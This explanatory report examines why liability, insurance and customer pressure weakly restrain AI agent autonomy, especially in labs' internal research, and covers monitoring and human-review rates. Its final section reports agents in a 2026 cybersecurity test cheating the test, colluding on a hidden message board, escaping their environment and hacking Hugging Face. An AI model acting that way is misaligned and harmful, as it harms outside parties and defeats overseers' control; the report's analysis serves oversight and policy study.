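# Where liability, insurance and customers do not restrain AI autonomy

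## How do liability, insurance and customers hold back AI autonomy?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or other software. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents take instructions in ordinary language, form plans and then act with little or no human oversight. An agent's autonomy is how much of a task it does without a person approving or checking its actions. This depends on what the agent can do and on what its operator permits. For example, the same agent can draft a refund for a clerk to approve or pay the refund itself.

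Human review costs money and slows work down, so businesses that sell or use agents have a reason to remove it. But people harmed by an agent can sue, insurers can refuse the risk or charge for it, and customers can leave. These market brakes penalize businesses that remove review too early. They look weak in four settings: AI research done by AI systems inside frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable general models), state and military use, crime, and cheap tasks whose errors a user can undo. Judging whether dangerous autonomy would appear first in those settings requires some idea of how the brakes work in ordinary commerce, and how well.

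### One case of each brake

The usual example of liability is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that a passenger who had already travelled could still claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Another page of the site ruled out claims made after travel, and the airline refused the refund. Air Canada argued that it could not be held liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member called this a "remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was "just a part of Air Canada's website". He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate, and awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest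 and fees.

The decision settles less than its fame suggests. Air Canada also relied on the terms of its tariff, but lost on that point because it never produced them. A company that did produce its terms might have done better. Moffatt could bring the claim without a lawyer because the tribunal is meant to make small disputes cheap to resolve. Many people with a similar grievance would have no such tribunal, or would not bother to file a claim.

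Insurers can act before any harm occurs, through the conditions they attach to cover. Andrews, in *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, interviewed Panos Leledakis, who runs a training academy and belongs to a US association of insurance advisers. He has started to see insurers look for a human in the loop when a business uses AI to communicate with clients, and for logs and audits of the AI's output. He could not confirm that AI governance is a standard criterion across the industry. This is one practitioner's impression, but it shows how insurers can limit AI autonomy, by asking whether a person checks the output and adjusting the cover accordingly.

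Restraint by customers is harder to document. The best evidence concerns how exposed a developer is to losing them. Two customers without long-term contracts supplied nearly a quarter of the 2025 revenue of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic's share prospectus, as summarized in IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*, lists lost customers and lower revenue among the possible results of a harmful incident. Both describe possible losses, and neither records a customer who left. Caution before purchase is easier to document. In a survey cited by Trout and colleagues, some 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their adoption of AI over possible errors and malfunctions.

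Customers also react mainly to harm that reaches them. Andrews mentions Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota company that is suing Google because the AI summaries in Google's search results falsely named it as a defendant in a lawsuit. One of Wolf River's customers, not one of Google's, cancelled a contract over the error. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that market forces reinforce liability when a product hurts its buyers, but provide much less discipline when the damage falls on outsiders, especially when it is catastrophic.

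### Why long tasks need review

Small error rates compound over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, errors at different steps are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance of finishing *n* steps without an error is 0.99 to the power *n*. That is about 90% for 10 steps, 37% for 100 steps and 0.004% for 1,000.

Suppose a reviewer who never misses an error checks an agent's work only at the end, and sends every faulty run back to the start. The agent then needs 273 steps, on average, to deliver one error-free 100-step task. If the reviewer checks after every ten steps and sends back only the faulty block, the average falls to about 111, but the reviewer has to make about eleven checks per finished task instead of roughly three.

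Both assumptions behind the 37% can be wrong. An agent can test the code it writes and try again when it gets an error message. If it repairs nine errors in ten, the effective error rate per step drops to 0.1%, and the chance of success over 100 steps rises to about 90%. Errors may also cluster. An agent that misreads its instructions at the start will make many mistakes in that run and perhaps none in the next. In the extreme case, 1% of runs go wrong at every step and the other 99% at none, so the average reliability per step is still 99%, but 99% of tasks succeed. The 37% therefore illustrates the effect of task length but is a poor forecast for any particular agent.

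Errors can also cluster across businesses, which mainly worries insurers. Trout and colleagues report that three model providers account for over 80% of deployments, so a single defect can cause the same error at many companies at once. They also report that the length of task that agents can complete without human intervention doubles roughly every four months, while consistency, robustness and predictability improve more slowly than capability. To keep the same chance of success on a task with twice as many steps, an agent has to halve its error rate per step. Without that improvement, a business that gives agents longer tasks has to review their work more.

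### When a business drops review

A simple formula captures the choice. Let *s* be the saving per run from dropping review, *p* the chance per run of an error that review would have caught, and *H* the total harm such an error does to everyone. Let *k* be the share of that harm, from 0 to 1, that falls on the party deploying the agent. Review averts expected harm of *p·H* per run, and the deployer would have borne only *k* of it. A deployer who looks only at its own average costs therefore drops review when

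*s* > *k·p·H*.

The three brakes all work through *k*. Damages raise it, lost customers raise it, and a premium that depends on review raises it.

The numbers below are illustrative and describe no real deployment. Review costs $100 per run and would catch an error in 1% of runs.

| Harm per error (*H*) | Expected harm per run (*p·H*) | The deployer drops review when |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $2 | always, even at *k* = 1 |
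| $50,000 | $500 | *k* is below 0.2 |
| $5,000,000 | $50,000 | *k* is below 0.002 |

When an error would cause $50,000 of harm, a $100 review averts $500 of expected harm per run. A deployer that bears half the harm keeps the reviewer, because the review saves it $250. A deployer that bears a tenth removes the reviewer, because the review would save it only $50. It gains $50 per run, while everyone else loses $450 in expected harm. Deployers also remove the reviewer when an error would cause only $200 of harm, but not because others bear part of it. Spending $100 to avert $2 of expected harm would be a waste even for a deployer that paid for every error in full.

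The last row is more reassuring than it should be, because it holds only if the deployer can pay its share of the harm. If the deployer can pay, a smaller share is enough to keep the reviewer in place as the harm grows, so these restraints should work best where the stakes are highest.

The probability *p* is the chance of an error that review would have caught, not the agent's error rate. If the reviewer is a tired employee who approves everything, *p* is close to zero and the business loses little by dropping the check, however dangerous the agent is.

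The harm in *Moffatt* was about C$650. If the chatbot gave such an answer in 1% of conversations, and every misled passenger sued and won, then by the formula human review would be worth C$6.50 per conversation to the airline. Review would usually cost more than that. Liability therefore gives Air Canada a reason to correct the chatbot's text, which it told Moffatt it would do, but little reason to have a person review each reply.

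### Companies that cannot pay

In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell analysed the limit on what a liable party, such as a deployer, can pay. He calls a party judgment-proof when it cannot pay in full what a court finds it owes. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability the same as one that creates $30,000, because either way they lose all they have.

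In his model a party spends *x* on care, and the chance of an accident, *p(x)*, falls as care rises. An accident causes a loss *L*, and the party has assets *y*. The best level of care for society minimises *x* + *p(x)·L*, the cost of care plus the expected loss. Under strict liability, where the party pays whenever it causes harm, a risk-neutral party with assets below *L* minimises *x* + *p(x)·y* instead, because an accident can cost it no more than *y*. The fewer assets the party has, the less care it takes, and below some level of assets it takes none.

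In the terms used above, *k* can be no larger than a company's assets divided by the harm it causes. A company with $1 billion in assets that causes $100 billion of harm bears at most 1% of it. Suppose, again only for illustration, that review costs $100 per run and would prevent such a disaster once in twenty million runs. The expected harm without review is $5,000 per run, fifty times the cost of the review. The company's own expected loss is only $50 per run, less than the review costs, so it drops the review. Its expected loss would still be $50 if the possible harm were $1 trillion, because it can't lose more than its assets.

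Shavell finds the problem milder under a negligence rule, where a party pays only if it took less than due care. Taking due care then removes the liability entirely, whereas under strict liability it only makes an accident less likely. Some parties therefore take due care even though their assets would not cover the loss. For AI agents, this incentive depends on what courts count as due care. A company with modest assets might keep its human reviewers if courts came to treat human review as part of due care, but it would have less reason to if they left the standard vague.

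The same shortage of assets makes insurance a weaker restraint. If the person with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium pays for liability they would never have borne. Parties with few assets may therefore rationally buy too little insurance or none, and no insurer then inspects them.

*Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies this to companies that sell legal help from AI. Many are early-stage companies with limited funds, and their potential liability far exceeds their assets. Their terms of service often limit liability too, which lowers *k* even for a provider that could pay. Suing is also hard for their users, because it requires the legal expertise and money they lacked when they turned to the AI.

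Frontier labs are much richer than these start-ups. Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $2 trillion, according to the Los Angeles Times, and shareholders in such a company have a lot to lose from a large judgment against it. But a company can't pay claims directly from its valuation, which could collapse in the same disaster that led to the claims.

### What insurers cover

Most insurance for AI risk today is what the industry calls silent cover. A policy for general liability, professional errors or cyberattacks does not mention AI, so it may pay for a loss that AI caused. Trout and colleagues say that most of insurers' exposure to AI risk comes from silent cover, and that it is unpriced and largely hidden. Several of them work in insurance, and the lead author works at a company that underwrites AI risk, so they have an interest in a larger market. Others, including the law firm Fenwick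 in *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, describe the position in the same way.

Insurers are starting to address AI explicitly in their policies. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy language for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three of them, all for commercial general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (a category that includes defamation) arising out of generative AI. A second removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and a third applies to a business's products and finished work. The insurer Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion that applies to almost any use or development of AI, for policies that cover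 directors, professional errors and fiduciary duties.

The exclusion's reach depends largely on the words "arising out of". Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, gives the example of a contractor who uses AI for one estimate and does the rest of the job by hand. If the estimate contributes to a later claim, the exclusion could apply.

The number of policies that contain such a clause is uncertain. Rosanes reports 4,078 state-level exclusion records up to 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force, compared with none in mid-2025. The count comes from Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors, and it measures filings with state regulators. A filing permits an insurer to use a form, but insurers often keep such forms in reserve, according to *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* from Big "I", the US association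 of independent insurance agents. In the early 2026 filings it describes, seven insurers accounted for over 60% of the generative AI exclusions.

Approval figures also differ. The Big "I" article gives an approval rate of over 41% and an outright disapproval rate below 1%. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, citing a report by The Information, says regulators approved more than 80% of requests. Filings still awaiting a decision may explain part of the gap. On either figure, regulators have rarely blocked requests.

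Insurers seem to have been slow to start using the forms. A vice president at Verisk, ISO's parent company, who helped write them, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* later referred to a "limited rollout" so far. In December, the law firm Stewarts found in *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) that insurers had not yet widely adopted cyber-policy AI exclusions that would hurt the victim of an attack by an AI agent. The firm was less confident about cover for the business whose agent carried out the attack.

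Insurers have commercial reasons to hesitate before excluding AI, since a policy with that exclusion is hard to sell to a business that uses AI everywhere. They also have few losses to learn from. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes the head of the insurance broker Marsh on "very limited claim activity to date".

Some insurers sell stand-alone AI policies instead. PYMNTS names Munich Re and several start-ups, whose policies have limits from $2 million to $50 million and annual premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand. Bloomberg Law notes that some policies cover only a declared model in its declared use, and that others exclude "black-box" systems that the buyer cannot explain, which could describe most large AI models. From 1 January 2027, the insurer Cowbell will offer US small and medium-sized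 businesses cover for agents that exceed their authority or act without a required approval, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*.

Insurance with these limits would cover many ordinary failures but very little of a disaster. The largest buyers have not obtained much more. In 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed people, that OpenAI had secured only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. That would pay 0.3% of a $100 billion loss. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, which relays the report, adds that OpenAI was considering a form of self-insurance from roughly $60 billion of investor funds.

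Anthropic made the same point to investors in its prospectus, warning that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). In a longer excerpt in the National Law Review, Anthropic calls the market for AI risks "nascent and evolving" and says it may be unable to buy some cover on reasonable terms, or at all. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits, so the warning does not prove that an insurer refused cover. Still, it is consistent with the reported size of OpenAI's cover and the low limits of the stand-alone policies.

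### What an exclusion does to care

Businesses sometimes become more careful when insurers withdraw. Insurance creates moral hazard, a weaker incentive to avoid harm because someone else will pay for it. In the earlier illustrative case, expected harm is $500 per run and review costs $100. Suppose the deployer is solvent and liable for the whole harm, its policy pays 90% of any loss, and the premium is the same with or without review. The deployer bears only $50 of the expected harm, so it drops the reviewer. If the insurer then excludes AI, the deployer would bear the full $500 without review, so it brings the reviewer back.

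The result changes if the insurer can see whether anyone reviews the agent's work, because it can then charge $450 more per run for unreviewed work, the loss it expects to pay. With the $50 that the deployer still bears, dropping review again costs $500, so the deployer keeps the reviewer despite being insured. An exclusion would then add nothing to the incentive, and it would take away the other things an insurer can do, which Trout lists as monitoring, safety conditions, coaching, investigating claims and researching safer methods. Whether these outweigh the moral hazard varies from market to market, and he acknowledges that some insurers have underpriced risk to win business or encouraged box-ticking.

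An insurance exclusion does not make a company more careful if the company could not pay its debts anyway, because its assets already cap what it can lose. The exclusion also removes the insurer, the one outside party with money at stake and a right to inspect. An exclusion can therefore improve care at a large solvent company but not at a start-up, where the judgment-proof problem is worst.

The effect of insurance on care depends largely on what insurers can observe. This is true in Shavell's 1986 model, and *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) reaches the same conclusion about rules that oblige parties to insure. Such rules tend to improve care when insurers can observe it and to reduce it when they cannot. The 1986 paper contrasts safety devices, which an insurer can verify cheaply, with behaviour such as how well a company trains its operators.

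Human review of an AI agent falls between the two. A log can record that a person clicked "approve" and how long they took, but not whether they understood what they approved. Insurers do not seem to have a clear view yet. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, considered their policyholders' management of AI risk adequate. In another survey they cite, only one business in five reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the gap is only suggestive.

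### Where the brakes fail

All of this assumes a business with paying customers, a court that will hear the claim, a defendant whom the court can reach, and errors expensive enough to justify review. If any one of these is missing, the incentive to keep a reviewer weakens. A lab that uses an agent only for its own research has no outside customers to lose, although outsiders whom the agent harms may still sue. A state or its armed forces may have legal immunity, which keeps *k* near zero however rich the defendant is. Criminals evade the courts by hiding or operating from abroad, and no insurer audits them. And where errors do only a few dollars of harm per run on average, as with the $200 mistake that happens once in a hundred runs, the deployer can bear the full loss and still have no reason to pay for review.

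## Which of these pressures reach a lab that uses AI for its own research?

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Most of them work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. A model may be deployed internally for a few months before release or for its whole working life. OpenAI's staff, for instance, had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. A lab can therefore answer to customers, courts and insurers for the product it sells while its researchers work with a newer model that nobody outside the lab has seen.

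### Customers, courts and insurers

Nobody outside the lab uses an internal agent, so no customer can cancel a contract over it or complain about it in public. Employees will notice when it fails, but released models are more likely to go through several rounds of testing and to draw feedback from a varied public. Stix and colleagues argue that labs have good commercial reasons to make a product safe and reliable before release, and weaker reasons to do so for a system used only internally.

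The lab still has customers for its products, and they might leave over an accident in the research department if they heard about it. Anthropic has a lot to lose, with revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 according to IT Masters Mag. But Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that the company's prospectus also warns that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation. If that is right, labs have less to gain from being careful, because a careless lab's rivals would share the damage from its accident and a careful lab would suffer for accidents it had no part in.

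Much of the law on defective products does not cover internal use either. In the United States, product liability generally applies to businesses that sell or otherwise distribute a defective product, and a warranty is a promise that comes with a sale. A lab that runs an agent only for itself has not sold or distributed it. If the agent introduced a defect into a model that the lab later sold, the lab could be liable, but the claim would concern the model it sold.

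Negligence law still applies in principle, because it does not require a sale. If a lab's internal agent damages another company's files, that company can sue if it can show that the lab owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the damage. The incidents of 2026, in which lab agents got into other organisations' systems, make such a claim plausible. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that harm from its models could lead to lawsuits, according to CBS News.

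A lawsuit against the lab could be hard to win. The victim has to trace the damage to the lab, and most of the evidence sits on the lab's own servers. Many courts also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses. No one has settled what reasonable care means for a lab's internal agents. Courts often look to industry practice to decide this, but only a handful of companies run research agents on this scale. Statutes could fill this gap, and Stix and colleagues found that most of the legal texts they examined use "deploy" in a sense that could include internal use.

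Insurers see little of how a lab uses AI for its own research. An underwriter can ask about the lab's research agents, but Stix and colleagues found no external oversight of what internal systems may access, so the underwriter would have little to check the answers against. OpenAI had reportedly secured a few hundred million dollars of cover in 2025, which is too little to give an insurer much influence over a company of that size.

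### Why a lab would want less review

Weak pressure from liability, insurance and customers lowers *k*, the share of the harm that the lab bears. Using AI for internal research also raises *s*, the saving from dropping review, because the lab saves time as well as wages.

AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable workers a frontier lab has. Stix and colleagues imagine a lab using its own models to go from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. The income from selling access to those models might then look small. Agents that keep stopping for human approval can't add nearly that much labour, because the supply of human attention limits how much they can do.

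Anthropic's agents already spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, which describes an October 2026 study of the company's workforce. Without the waiting, a session would take a fifth of the time, but the real gain would be smaller because an employee can direct other agents while one waits, and some of the waiting is for instructions the agent needs. One engineer quoted in NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention." The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude now produces code so fast that human review has become the constraint.

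Gains in AI research can also compound, because a better model speeds up work on its successor. Suppose two labs each need 12 months to build a new model without help from AI. One keeps close review, and each of its models shortens the next development cycle by 10%. The other drops review, and each of its models shortens the next cycle by 20%. The second lab is 1.2 months ahead after two models and 8.8 months ahead after five. The percentages are invented, and real gains may run into other limits, such as computing power. Still, a lab that expects anything like this will see even a modest delay from review as a serious disadvantage.

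Competition gives labs another reason to keep their best systems internal. Rivals can use and study a model once it is on sale, but they learn much less about one used only inside the lab. Stix and colleagues therefore expect labs to release less as the stakes rise. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports internal measurements of how well the company's models predict text, and concedes that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". OpenAI published them anyway because it thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

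The evidence that labs hold models back for competitive reasons is thin, as Stix and colleagues admit. One of their examples, OpenAI's Voice Engine, stayed inside the company for more than a year before its release, but OpenAI seems to have delayed it out of caution. There is much stronger evidence that labs want to automate research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic's prospectus as making "closing the loop", or having its models build their successors, its core business plan. He says Anthropic also claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Mowshowitz is a commentator who thinks AI could kill everyone, and he reads the document critically.

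### Permissions and refusals

Stix and colleagues expect AI systems used inside a lab to have wider permissions than its products do, though they call the comparison speculative because labs publish little about what happens internally. They distinguish permission to read a lab's code, data and computing clusters from permission to write new code and permission to execute it. An agent that does research from start to finish needs most of these permissions, because it has to read papers on the internet, write the code for an experiment, run it on the lab's computers and merge the result into the lab's codebase. Without deliberate limits, it might also be able to alter its own weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), the training of its successor or the software that monitors it. A customer's agent would normally have access to none of these.

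Internal systems may also refuse fewer requests than a lab's products do. Labs train products to turn down harmful requests, but their researchers also experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. Labs keep these models from the public because people could misuse them. An internal tool built on one would carry out harmful requests that the lab's products would refuse. Stix and colleagues add that safeguards often reduce what a model can do, so a lab under pressure to work faster has a reason to weaken them for its own staff.

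Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before it takes effect. It analysed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 20,000. This is far from the unguarded system that Stix and colleagues had earlier feared. However, the low block rate alone doesn't show whether the agents behave well or the monitor misses a lot.

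People review very little of the work that the monitors check. A second system at Anthropic examines transcripts of the agents' work afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for more automated review, of which about 50 go to a human. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* puts the flagged share at one or two transcripts per 1,000. These figures imply that the system examines 50 to 100 million transcripts a week and that one in one to two million reaches a person this way. Employees also supervise the agents they start themselves, so total human review is higher, but Anthropic's figures do not show how closely employees check that work.

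### How much autonomy labs report

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is the most direct published measure of AI autonomy in a lab's own research. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy with no human in the loop). At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises, and Anthropic says that Claude "leads" such work. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured work had reached AL5.

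The trend is more informative than the exact figure. Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages, and no other lab has to use the same method. Anthropic also acknowledges the risk in having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work. "Leads" still includes a human supervisor, but the index does not measure whether the supervisor would catch a serious error, which determines *p* in the earlier formula.

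OpenAI uses a different measure. In September 2026 it announced that it had an automated "research intern", which OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines as a system that can complete clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) points out that OpenAI had met this goal "according to its own metrics". OpenAI's next goal, for March 2028, is an automated researcher that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision.

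The details suggest that OpenAI's agents still need a lot of help. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, and a substantial minority involved none. Both figures exclude tasks that failed or had unclear outcomes, and an AI classifier judged the results, so they do not measure how often an agent can work alone on a task of that length. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, and very little of what the agents write is high-level planning.

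OpenAI also reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. Agent time had been below human time until June. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Anthropic's October study gives a ratio of six to one for agents that employees direct, but the two companies may count hours differently. Both ratios still show that a researcher who supervises agents has less than an hour of attention for each hour the agents run.

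All these figures come from companies with an interest in them. A lab may want to look advanced if it is raising money, or well supervised if it fears regulation. Outside checks have been limited. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research and did not think it adequately supported its conclusion. METR found that a survey of how staff used the model was weak evidence, partly because the sample was small, and that the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

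METR has since had deeper access to Anthropic. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a wide range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. The estimate measures speed rather than autonomy. Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks and some of the findings that mattered most to METR's conclusions about risk, so METR could not show outsiders everything it relied on, even though Anthropic had invited it to investigate.

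### Self-interest as a brake

The best argument against worrying about internal deployment is that a lab is the first to be harmed by its own agents. If an agent writes broken code, the lab's engineers have to fix it. If it corrupts an experiment, the lab wastes computing time and may draw the wrong conclusion about what to build next. If a model's weights are stolen, the lab could lose its lead. The lab bears these losses even if nobody sues, and no other company has staff who understand the models as well.

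Labs do sometimes act when AI agents harm them. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service in which it trained its models and later restored it with tighter restrictions. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models it meant to release. The agents had also harmed another company, so damage to OpenAI itself was probably not the only motive.

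A second restriction began on 7 August, when OpenAI confined its newest model, Astra, to more secure research environments because of early evidence that it might have critical cyberattack capabilities. Over the following week, the computing power allotted to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the research that OpenAI analysed, and other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. A lab can therefore restrict its most dangerous model without leaving much computing power idle, which should make it more willing to do so. But the work moves to models outside those restrictions, and a measure that held up the whole research programme would be much more disruptive.

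Expert supervisors are an advantage, but they have more to supervise. Code changes per engineer at Anthropic rose about fivefold in six months, though NDTV reports the study's caveat that more code is not necessarily better. Setting up, directing and supervising AI took up 22% of interactive AI sessions in spring 2026, up from 10% the previous autumn. An expert who has to skim five times as many changes may catch fewer errors than a less expert colleague who has time to read them.

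The larger limitation is that self-interest covers only the lab's own losses, which can be a small part of the total.

| Harm | Loss to the lab | Loss to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Broken research code | Engineers' time and delay | Usually none |
| Corrupted experiment | Wasted computing and a wrong conclusion | None, unless the error reaches a product |
| Stolen model weights | Its lead over rivals | Whatever the thief does with the model |
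| Flaw passed on to later models | Retraining, if the lab finds the flaw | Harm from every product that carries it |
| Damage to another company's systems | Clean-up, reputation and any damages it has to pay | The rest of the damage |

For the first two kinds of harm, *k* is close to 1, and the lab has very strong reason to keep a reviewer. Stolen weights are a mixed case. Anthropic's prospectus names hostile states and its own employees as possible thieves, and the company has every reason to guard against both, but someone who used a stolen model for cyberattacks could do far more damage to others than the theft did to Anthropic. Self-interest protects against inherited flaws only if the lab notices them, and the prospectus warns that they could be "difficult to detect or remediate", as CBS News reports.

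The formula from the previous section can separate the two kinds of loss. Let *a* be what an error costs the lab directly, *b* what it costs outsiders, and *j* the share of *b* that the lab expects to pay through lawsuits or lost business. The lab drops review when

*s* > *p*·(*a* + *j·b*).

Suppose a lab can pay someone $100 per run to check which outside systems an agent has touched. In 1% of runs, the check would prevent an error that costs the lab $2,000 and outsiders $1 million. The check averts $10,020 of expected harm per run, but only $20 of that would fall directly on the lab. The lab has a financial reason to pay for the check only if it expects to bear at least 0.8% of the outsiders' losses.

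Outsiders benefit from some of the review a lab does for its own sake. A person who reads an agent's full log to find out why an experiment failed may also notice that the agent broke into someone else's server. But to save reviewers' time, a lab could replace this reading with automated tests of whether the code works, which would protect the experiment but miss the break-in. So which checks a lab drops may matter more to outsiders than how many it drops.

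Labs may also care about outsiders for reasons other than profit. Anthropic devoted about 6% of its AI research computing to safety work in a sample week in July 2026, an estimate it calls conservative. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) explains that the company is also a public benefit corporation, which Delaware law requires to balance its shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect most of its directors. However, Delaware law lets shareholders, but not the people affected, sue to enforce this balancing duty.

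## What happened when lab agents broke their limits in 2026, and who paid?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The case is unusually well documented because OpenAI published a technical report and let outside researchers read the agents' logs. It also directly tests whether self-interest or the threat of a lawsuit makes a lab protect outsiders from its internal agents.

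### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. To pass a task, an agent must break into a program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full capabilities, so it ran the test without many of the safeguards in its products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that the company had no plans to release. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to work with other agents. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part.

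OpenAI had meant the agents to work alone and offline. But some tasks were impossible, because no agent could break in through the weakness the task specified. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave notes for one another in a software service they all used. The notes grew into a message board.

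METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched were on the board. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack. Agents with different tasks divided up the work, and one agent sent hundreds of assignments to others.

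From 11 to 13 July, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, collected credentials and copied four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also used an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, and a user's account at another company that OpenAI doesn't name. The direct harm to Hugging Face's customers seems to have been small. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found the agents had reached only five customer datasets, all apparently related to ExploitGym or a similar test.

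Investigators disagree about the purpose of the attack. Hugging Face's team thought the agents were looking for solutions to the test, and OpenAI also calls this a main reason. METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. They had already worked out the correct flags by cheating, but they had read a paper about the test and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

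Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack went beyond their task. Some of these refused to take part, while others carried on. One agent stopped because of the harm it might do, then continued after another agent posted a go-ahead.

METR's account is the closest to independent, but it has limits. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each so long that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the account notes it. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. It did not examine how OpenAI detected or responded to the attack, so that part comes from OpenAI alone.

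### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out. OpenAI's two reports give these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to the ExploitGym test, but on-call staff advise that they need not stop it |
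| 5 July | After another alert, responders find that agents have taken control of the shared software service, and OpenAI takes it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents get back onto the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the intrusion affected its own data |
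| 19 July | An alert warns OpenAI of unusual activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face |

OpenAI therefore did not link the attack to its agents until twelve days after they got back online, and by then the attack had been over for a week. Hugging Face had caught and contained it without knowing who was responsible.

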